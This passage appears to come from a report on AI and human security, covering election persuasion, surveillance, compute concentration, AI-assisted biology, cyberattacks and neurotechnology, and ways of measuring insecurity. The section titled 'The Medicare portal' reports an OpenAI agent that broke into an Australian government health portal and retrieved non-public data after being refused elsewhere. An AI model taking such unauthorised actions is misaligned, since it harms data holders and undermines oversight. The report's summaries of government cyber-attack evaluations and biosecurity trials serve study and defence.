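Measured effects on real elections have been much smaller than these results might suggest. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested American campaign advertisements in 59 experiments and found that an advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2017 study by Allcott and Gentzkow, which found that fake news reached mainly people who already agreed with it and persuaded few others.

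Voters may also be harder to move on a familiar candidate than on a policy they have rarely considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the chatbot moved likely voters for the opposing candidate by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The US effect may have been smaller because most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier.

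Hackenburg's team paid their participants, whose conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A campaign has to find people willing to talk for that long, and its opponents can use AI too. Suppose an electorate of a million voters is evenly divided, and a campaign's chatbot holds a full conversation with 2% of them. About 10,000 of those people support the other side. If 5% of them change their minds and 15% of those still hold the new view on election day, the campaign wins over 75 voters and improves its margin by 150 votes. If the chatbot reaches half the electorate instead, the margin improves by 3,750 votes, or about 0.4 percentage points. Because the gain depends so heavily on reach, a company whose chatbot millions of people already use may have more influence than a campaign with a more persuasive one.

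The United Nations panel says there are documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but its detailed account is more cautious. It describes robocalls that used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to discourage people from voting in a primary, and a forged recording of an opposition figure that spread shortly before a parliamentary election. Neither example shows how many votes changed. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election, but that dispute was about digital interference more broadly, including whether a platform had favoured one candidate, which the platform denied.

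Many political deepfakes are not meant to deceive anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no deceptive intent in half of the cases. This evidence makes it unlikely that AI decided many elections up to 2024, but it can't rule out small effects. A shift of 0.4 points could decide a close contest and would be almost impossible to detect.

### Cheaper surveillance

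AI can also let a government watch its citizens with far fewer staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180, and also relied on a large network of informers. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to read one person's messages from one day. Checking a million people would then take almost 21,000 officers working eight hours a day. If software scans all the messages and flags one person in a thousand, 21 officers can check the people it flags.

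If only 100 of the million people are organising a protest, at least 900 of the 1,000 the software flags are not organisers. These mistakes would waste the time of a government trying to catch organisers, but it might accept them if its aim were to frighten people.

In *"A million calls an hour"*, an August 2025 investigation for the *Guardian*, Davies and Abraham reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been using Microsoft's cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The military's own servers couldn't hold the calls of a whole population. Cloud storage let officers go back and listen to calls by people they hadn't suspected at the time.

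Israel's military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it. Microsoft said in September 2025 that its own review had found evidence supporting parts of the journalists' report, including the use of its storage and AI services, and it disabled some of the unit's services. The journalists' exposure of the programme and Microsoft's response were a form of accountability. But the people whose calls the unit recorded had no say in it, and an intelligence agency can move its data to another provider.

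Some evidence indicates that surveillance suppresses protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines facial recognition purchases by Chinese local governments during the 2010s and finds that governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Where they had bought more, weather that normally favours protest led to less protest than it did where they had bought less. The governments may have strengthened their police in other ways at the same time, so the cameras may not explain the whole effect. The study is still better evidence than a list of installed cameras, because it measures what people did afterwards.

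### Ruling with fewer willing staff

A government that knows who its opponents are still needs people willing to act against them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had a large staff and many informers, but it could not save the government when others who worked for the state were unwilling to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

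Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and soldiers would remove this protection. No government has yet replaced its security forces with machines, so their argument remains a forecast. Office work is easier to automate. Suppose a ruler wants to stop pensions for 50,000 people who signed a petition. If clerks handle the payments, hundreds of them must take part, and any of them might delay, refuse or tell a journalist. With software, a few technicians can do it in an afternoon. The ruler still needs those technicians, but a dozen people are easier to reward or watch than several hundred.

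Automated administration can do serious harm even in a democracy that doesn't intend it. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored applicants for risk. Many had to repay large sums and fell into debt. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The case shows how far such errors can spread and why it matters that people outside the system can challenge them. Automation may sometimes protect citizens too, since paying every eligible person automatically gives officials fewer chances to demand bribes.

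### Who controls computing power

Developing and running advanced AI requires large amounts of computing power. In 2025, according to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable AI models. Some steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated. Nvidia has at least 80% of the world market for designing AI chips, as does TSMC for making the most advanced chips and ASML for the lithography machines used to print them.

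These figures measure where the machines are, not political power. They leave out secret facilities, and a company may own computers in another country. But a country that depends on foreign systems can become vulnerable to pressure. If its tax office and hospitals run on one foreign provider's AI, that provider's government could threaten to cut them off during a trade dispute, and the threat might work even if the government never carried it out.

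A company can also influence politics through its model's answers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same AI, its developer could decide which positions it can be used to argue for. Governments can shape answers as well. The United Nations panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because state media had influenced the models' training text. These forms of influence could reinforce the loss of economic power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people with less income and bargaining power have fewer ways to resist them.

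Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this leverage because the developer can't withdraw them. Their users can keep sensitive data in their own country and adapt the model to a local language. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor stop misuse. A country that adopts them would still need chips and electricity, but a foreign company could no longer suddenly switch off its public services.

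### What citizens can do with the same tools

AI can also help people hold governments to account. In Brazil, volunteers on a project called Operação Serenata de Amor built a program that searches the expense claims of members of Congress and flags suspicious ones, such as unusually expensive meals. A few people could not have read so many receipts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, if they can reach an audience.

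Talking with AI can also leave people better informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A chatbot can therefore correct false beliefs or spread them, depending on what its developer or user asks it to do.

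AI translation could bring more people into public life by letting them read a budget or a court ruling in their own language. But the United Nations panel notes that AI works well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". A similar mistake in voting instructions or a legal notice could deprive someone of their rights. The people with the least access to official information may also get the least reliable translations.

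Venezuela's 2024 presidential election shows how much citizens can do with digital tools, but also the limits of their power. Opposition volunteers collected printed tally sheets from most of the voting machines, scanned them and published them online, so that anyone could check the evidence that Nicolás Maduro had lost. When reporting became dangerous, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated news presenters to avoid showing their own faces. The electoral authority and the supreme court still declared Maduro the winner, and he began a new term in January 2025.

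## When AI combines with biology, computer networks and neurotechnology

People also combine AI with laboratories, hospital networks and devices that record brain activity. These combinations can reduce the skill or money needed to do harm. They can connect systems that used to fail separately, so that a failure in one causes failures in others. They can also produce data, or a degree of control, that neither technology offered alone.

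### How combinations change the risk

Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to carry out a certain kind of attack, and one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.01. If AI raises the number of people with the skill to a million, the expected number with both rises to one, although nobody has become more malicious. This calculation assumes that skill is the only obstacle, but real attackers also need materials, money and time, and the police may catch them.

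Connections between systems add a different kind of risk. A hypothetical hospital depends on five systems, for electricity, test results, prescriptions, payments and phones. If each works 99.5% of the time, each is down for just under two days a year. If they fail independently and any one failure disrupts the hospital, the hospital is disrupted for about nine days a year. An attacker, or an AI system with access to all five, could also spread a problem from one to the next.

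*Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025), a British government review, describes two past cyberattacks. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, where industrial machinery depended on ordinary computers. In 2016 the Mirai attack used large numbers of cheap, poorly secured household devices to disrupt services including Twitter and Netflix. The devices' owners might not have noticed, because the attack harmed other people.

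Combining AI with neurotechnology can also reveal something new about a person. A headband that measures electrical activity at the scalp records voltages that its wearer can't interpret. An algorithm trained on many such recordings may be able to estimate whether she is alert or drowsy, which is information her employer may want.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI may raise threat, vulnerability and consequence at once, for instance by helping attackers, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If AI raised each by half, the formula, which multiplies the three, would give about 3.4 times the original risk (1.5³). Because the formula has limits, this is only a rough guide to how modest increases can multiply.

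It is hard to predict which combinations will matter. The British review started with 46 technologies, which make 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three. Its researchers studied 11 pairs, chosen partly by how often the two technologies appeared together in academic searches. That method favours dangers that researchers already write about. None of the 20 experts in the UK government research on convergence named a group of three or more technologies, so official lists are less useful for identifying unexpected dangers than familiar ones.

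### AI and biology

AI models do well on written biology tests and outperform experts on some of them. This has led to concern that they could help novices do laboratory work that once took years of training, including work that could contribute to a biological weapon. But laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination.

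Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gave novices these skills. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The AI models didn't have their usual safety filters.

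The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). Almost everyone had expected more successes and a much larger benefit from AI.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

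Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI made no difference. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

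Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range again included no benefit. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

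The trial included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released that model in May 2025 with added safeguards because the company could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The trial tested similar people. Its results make a very large benefit from that generation of models less likely, but don't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

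Developers have since become more concerned about their newer models. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded team with trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer that a novice would follow. However, a developer's assessment of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent experiment.

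No published randomised trial has tested novices with 2026 models in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if future models have better tools or control automated equipment.

The trial also couldn't measure how many people would try. Suppose AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and its encouragement leads ten times as many people to try. The expected number of successes would then rise 14-fold, mostly because of the extra attempts. A safeguard that deters people at the start could therefore matter more than one that slows them down near the end.

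The same combination can help contain outbreaks. If cases double every five days, a health agency that detects an outbreak ten days sooner faces a quarter as many cases. On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot, which used AI to search news reports, warned its clients about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Health Organization learned of the cases the same day, partly from a notice on the city health commission's website, so AI gave little advantage then. An early warning is useful only if officials have the tests, staff and authority to act on it.

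AI can also expose gaps in existing defences. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could evade some of this software. They worked with the companies to fix it before publishing. The improved software still missed about 3% of the versions they thought most likely to work, and it protects people only if companies use it.

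### What AI can do to a computer network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well leading models can attack computers. It gives them self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

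AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute has shortened its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks AI can complete autonomously is doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. At the newer rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt.

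These figures could be too high or too low. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process, which kept the results comparable but understated what the models could do. It had too few long tasks to tell how much further the newest models might go.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in factories and power stations.

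The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. A real power company may have staff who notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. The tests are good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack without human help, but they don't show how often it would succeed against a defended network. AISI is adding active defences to future tests.

Evidence from real networks is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%. The agency says hackers, some of them state-backed, use AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. However, the number of warnings also depends on how closely the agency looks for threats, and the total doesn't show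 how many attacks would have failed without AI.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

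OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. Nobody has reported that the breach interrupted care.

The slow response is more worrying. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems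 had missed the breach. A criminal who had found the same weakness could have used those months to look for something more valuable.

OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend, so nobody seems to have meant any harm. Defenders still have to keep such an agent out, and they have even less chance of predicting its target.

Australia's response addresses both the developer and the old computer systems. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make AI companies disclose such incidents, and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the portal was an older system, and the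 government has ordered a search of its computers for similar weaknesses by March 2027. The search could make people safer sooner than the law, which ministers plan to introduce in parliament next year.

### How a computer failure harms people

Most computer failures are an inconvenience. A failure crosses Owen's threshold only when many people lose something vital and can't get it another way in time. A clinic without its computers can write prescriptions on paper for a day, but after a month it may have lost track of what each patient takes.

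The clearest evidence that cyberattacks harm people comes from hospitals. In June 2024 criminals disabled computers at Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals. Over the following months, the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. King's College Hospital later concluded that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors in a patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by the US Medicare programme in attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

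A cyberattack on a payment system can also affect patient care. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments in the United States, left many hospitals unable to check patients' insurance or collect money. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported an effect on patient care. A small clinic with little cash might have to stop paying its nurses even though its own computers still worked.

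A power cut can affect hospitals, payments and homes at the same time. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, which they could do because the switches still worked without the damaged computers. A longer cut would have been much more dangerous in winter.

None of these attacks is known to have depended on AI, but they show how much harm a successful attack can do. AISI's tests suggest that AI could make attacks more common. Whether deaths would rise in proportion depends on defences and how quickly staff can switch to another method. Spare equipment and practised manual routines protect patients against human hackers, AI agents and ordinary software faults.

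### Damage that outlasts the attack

A brief cyberattack can cause a lasting loss of trust. In December 2025, hackers broke into Manage My Health, a private portal that gives New Zealanders access to their medical information. They compromised more than 400,000 documents, and about 90% of the affected patients were from the Northland region. Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* reports that the country's privacy commissioner found the breach had significantly damaged trust in health portals. Many patients learned only afterwards that they had an account. The commissioner didn't blame AI for the attack, but warned that AI could amplify such weaknesses.

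Suppose 50,000 patients use a portal and 10% stop after a breach. If one in 100 of those who leave then misses an important test result each year, 50 patients a year go without treatment they need. Repairing the software does not by itself reduce that number, which falls only if patients come back or the clinic finds another way to reach them.

New Zealand plans a new portal for Northland in 2027, so the loss of trust from the breach could affect a service that wasn't involved in it. The commissioner recommended that officials and the company meet people there in person. Meetings cost more than a software update, but people who didn't know they had an account have good reason to want an explanation before they accept another one.

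A cyberattack can also destroy the organisation that provides a service. MediSecure, an Australian company that handled electronic prescriptions, disclosed an attack in 2024 that exposed information about 12.9 million people, and later went into administration. Patients could still get their medicines because another company had taken over the national prescription service the year before. If MediSecure had still been the only provider, its collapse might have harmed far more people than the data theft did.

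### Using AI to repair software

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI notes that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. In October 2026, according to Information Age, Australian officials took government websites offline and repaired flaws that researchers had found using AI. The repairs interrupted services, but officials could choose when to make them.

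There is also evidence that AI can repair the software flaws it finds. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The organisers knew where most of the flaws were and could check the repairs. Checking repairs is harder in a hospital, where an update might stop a scanner from working.

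The benefit also depends on how quickly people install security updates. If a software company publishes an update today and a hospital installs it in 60 days, attackers have two months to work out which flaw it fixes. AI could let them do this in hours. Rich technology companies may therefore become safer while small hospitals and poorer governments, with old machines and few technicians, become less safe.

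One remedy is to give defenders access to powerful models first. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for defence. A delay helps only if the organisations that run essential services receive both the tools and people who can use them. AISI expects that capabilities developers now control may become more widely accessible over time, so the defenders' advantage is probably temporary.

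### What AI can infer from the brain

Neurotechnology ranges from electrodes implanted in the brain to consumer headbands that monitor sleep. The raw signals are hard to interpret, but AI can learn which patterns go with which movements, words or states of mind. A device may then act on what it infers. For example, some implants for Parkinson's disease adjust their electrical stimulation as the brain's activity changes. In a 2024 trial of only four people, Oehrn and colleagues found that this roughly halved the time patients spent with their most troublesome symptom, compared with constant stimulation.

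How much AI can infer depends heavily on the equipment and the person's cooperation. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), by Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth, described a program that could recover the gist of a story from a listener's brain activity. Each of the three participants first spent about 16 hours in an MRI scanner to train the program. A version trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance, and participants could defeat the program by silently telling themselves a different story. Tang and Huth have since reduced the training to about an hour, but it still requires a willing person and a very large scanner.

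Portable equipment gives much poorer results. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy and colleagues recorded volunteers' brain activity while they typed sentences, then used an AI model to work out the text. With magnetic sensors, which need a specially shielded room, the model got about 32% of characters wrong. With scalp electrodes, which many consumer headbands use, it got 67% wrong. A headband can't read its wearer's private thoughts at that accuracy.

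Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had severe paralysis and brain implants. They decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. This could let someone communicate without the tiring effort of trying to speak. It could also reveal words that the person meant to keep private, so the researchers tested a safeguard that starts decoding only after the user imagines a particular phrase.

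Neurotechnology can affect people's livelihoods without reading their thoughts. Suppose a haulage firm makes 1,000 drivers wear headbands that detect drowsiness, and 50 of the drivers are drowsy. The headbands correctly flag 45 of those 50, but also flag 95 of the 950 who are alert, so about two-thirds of the flagged drivers are fit to work. Offering flagged drivers a break may prevent crashes, but docking their pay would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

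The evidence that companies collect neural data is stronger than the evidence that they use it against people. In *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), Genser, Damianos and Yuste examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Customers can't change their brains the way they would change a stolen password. A recording that reveals little today may also reveal more in ten years, when a company analyses it with a better model.

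UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), the recommendation includes protections for neural data and for other information that could reveal mental states. Covering this other information matters because a company might infer fatigue or distress from someone's eye movements or heart rate without recording their brain activity. The commission also lists surveillance, coercion and military use as possible misuses of neurotechnology, and notes its potential benefits for health and inclusion.

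According to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025), UNESCO's neurotechnology standards contain more than 100 recommendations and address the possibility that companies might advertise to people while they dream. Such advertising remains speculative. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* describes a more familiar concern, that products could influence people's behaviour or make them dependent.

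UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology ethics is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains. Governments must still pass laws to limit what neural data employers may collect, or to require companies to ask before they sell it. These laws may be hard to enforce, because companies can send the data abroad almost instantly.

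UNESCO's standards cover a device's whole life, from design to disposal, and patients have already suffered when a company abandoned its product. Second Sight, an American company, made implants that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. When it ran short of money around 2020, it stopped supporting the implants, leaving more than 350 people worldwide with a device in their eye that they might never be able to get repaired.

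## Measuring human security over time

To show that a technology is slowly eroding people's security, researchers have to measure that security the same way several times, ideally starting before the technology arrives. In a doctoral thesis, Purser (2017) noted that two decades after UNDP drew attention to human security, there was still no public dataset that tracked it across countries and years. Purser built one, but only for personal security, meaning how vulnerable people are to violence.

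Some of the existing broader measures count the years people live above a minimum standard, while others record people's fears or how satisfied they are with their lives. A technology could worsen the results on one measure without changing the others.

### Years above a minimum standard

The measure that Paris criticised comes from King and Murray's *Rethinking Human Security* (2002). It counts the years a person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty", which means being below a threshold in any of five areas: income, health, education, democracy or political freedom.

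King and Murray set the thresholds very low. A person falls below a threshold by living on less than $365 a year (in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power), having less than five or six years of schooling, or having no vote in any free and fair election that affects their life. The health threshold is 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), where paralysis of all four limbs scores about 0.2. They left political freedom for later work because nearly all existing measures rated governments rather than the political security of their citizens.

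In plain notation, the formula is:

**Y = sum over all future years t of S(t) × [1 − P(t)]**

Y is the expected number of secure years. S(t) is the chance that a person is alive in year t, and P(t) is the chance that, if alive, they are in generalized poverty that year. For example, if a woman has a 90% chance of being alive in 2046 and, if alive, a 20% chance of being below a threshold, that year adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to her expected secure years. Adding up the values for every year gives her total. The full formula can also give distant years less weight.

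Suppose life expectancy in a country is 70 years and people spend 20% of their lives below a threshold. A newborn can expect 70 × 0.8 = 56 secure years. If the share rises to 30%, the figure falls to 49, although life expectancy hasn't changed. If this happened steadily over 20 years, expected secure years would fall by about four months each year, and few people would notice as it happened.

A fall from 56 to 49 could also come from earlier deaths. If the share stayed at 20% and life expectancy dropped to about 61, the result would be the same, so a government should publish both the share and life expectancy. It should also calculate the measure for newborns. An average over everyone alive falls as a population ages, because older people have fewer years left, even if nobody's life has become less secure.

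The measure treats a year in poverty as completely lost. *The Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy index* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) lets the user choose how much of the year to count as lost. If half is counted, the formula in The Business Post's *Exploring a new measure of human development* (2022) gives 63 years at the start of the example and 59.5 at the end, a fall of 3.5 years instead of 7. The two results differ only because of the value judgment about a year in poverty.

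Data are a bigger obstacle, because statisticians need to know each person's income, health, schooling and political rights, and most countries collect these in separate surveys. If 10% of people are below the income threshold and 10% are below the schooling threshold, the share in generalized poverty could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how many are below both. A version that uses income alone is easier, and IISD describes a study that used data from 90 countries to estimate poverty-free life expectancy.

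Low thresholds make the measure good at identifying severe deprivation but poor at detecting most of the harms that people attribute to AI in rich countries. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of becoming a programmer still earns far more than the threshold of $365 a year. Citizens whose votes no longer influence a heavily automated government still have the right to vote, so the measure would not detect their loss of influence.

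### What people fear

King and Murray recognised that people might feel insecure without being in generalized poverty. A car worker in Detroit who expects to lose his job may judge his situation by a much higher standard than the global poverty line. They also thought people tend to overestimate threats to their security.

In 2022, UNDP measured how insecure people feel with an experimental Index of Perceived Human Insecurity. It uses 17 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and experiences. UNDP scores each answer as 1 (insecure) or 0 (secure) and takes a weighted average. A third of the weight goes to fear of war, civil war and terrorism, a third to money, food, medicine, jobs and children's education, and a third to crime and safety in the neighbourhood.

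UNDP found that fewer than one person in seven felt secure or relatively secure. Even in the most developed countries, less than a quarter did. These figures cover 74 countries and territories with about 81% of the world's people, but UNDP could compare results over time for only 31 of them, with 27% of the world's people. Its finding that insecurity is rising in most countries is therefore based on a much smaller share of the world than its finding that insecurity is widespread.

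The link between insecurity and distrust holds even among people satisfied with their finances. In that group, 44% of those who felt relatively secure said most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of those who felt very insecure.

The index would barely register many of AI's effects. None of its questions concern digital technology or surveillance. Worry about losing or finding a job makes up only a fifteenth of the score, so if AI made another 30% of the population worry about this, the index would rise by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same increase in fear of war would raise it by 0.033. Koundouri and Dellis, in *Human Security*, report that critics of the concept object to giving different kinds of insecurity equal weight. In this index, equal weights could let fear of a distant war hide a real decline in job security.

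Other surveys are more encouraging. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What makes people feel safe* reports that most people in 2023 felt at least as safe as they had five years earlier. The foundation points out that countries' average percentile rank for political stability was also unchanged between 2019 and 2023. But that average would hardly move even if every country became less stable, because one country can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Detecting a general decline in stability therefore requires a measure with a fixed scale.

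In a post about gains in perceived safety, SDG16+ (2025) suggests that falling homicide rates affect people's everyday sense of safety more than geopolitical threats do. That could explain much of the difference from UNDP's results, since a person may feel safer walking home while worrying more about war or work. The surveys also cover different years and countries.

Some indices combine security with things it may affect. The International Institute of Social Studies measures personal security and trust together, using homicide figures, crime reports and questions about whether people trust others. A combined score can show that a society is deteriorating, but it can't show whether insecurity reduces trust, because it includes both. Paris identified this problem in broad definitions of human security.

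### How satisfied people are

In life satisfaction surveys, people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Analysts can add WELLBYs across people and years, counting every point equally (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2020). If average satisfaction in a city of 100,000 people falls from 7.5 to 7.4 for a year, the city loses 10,000 WELLBYs.

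The British government uses WELLBYs to compare policies. Its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommended a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, and the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics puts the current value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. At the latter value, the city's loss would be worth about £159 million. Such a figure lets a minister compare a small, widespread harm with the cost of preventing it.

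Counting every point equally also hides who bears the loss. The city would lose the same 10,000 WELLBYs if 2,000 people fell from 7 to 2 and nobody else's score changed. King and Murray's approach and Owen's threshold both give priority to people in the worst situations. Life satisfaction scores are more sensitive to mild harm, so analysts need to report how the losses are distributed as well as the total.

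People can also adapt to worse conditions. Suppose a woman loses a secure job and takes unpredictable agency shifts, and her rating of her life falls from 7 to 6. Two years later she still works the same shifts but rates her life at 6.8. Researchers can't tell from her score whether she has found new friends and interests, which would be a real improvement, or has stopped expecting anything better.

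The standard WELLBY leaves out children, which is a serious gap for assessing how chatbots affect teenagers. According to the Centre for Economic Performance, researchers lacked a consistent way to value changes in children's wellbeing, and its researcher Isaac Parkes has proposed a separate measure for children.

| What happens | Years above the thresholds | UNDP's insecurity index | Life satisfaction |
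|---|---|---|---|
| The state watches people without their knowledge | Missed, unless a political threshold covers it | Missed | Missed |
| Doctors lose the ability to work without AI | Missed until patients die or become severely ill | Missed until patients can't get treatment | Missed until patients suffer |
| People get used to worse jobs | Counted only if they fall below a threshold | Hunger counted, but worry may fade | Partly missed |
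| Workers fear losing jobs they still have | Missed | Counted, with little weight | Counted if they become less satisfied |

People may not know about surveillance or lost skills until something goes wrong, so these harms hardly appear in any of the three measures and have to be measured directly.

### Showing that a technology was the cause

Even an accurate measure of decline doesn't show what caused it. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that analysts need satisfaction scores from before and after a change to calculate its effect in WELLBYs. They also need to estimate what would have happened without the change, which usually means finding a comparison group.

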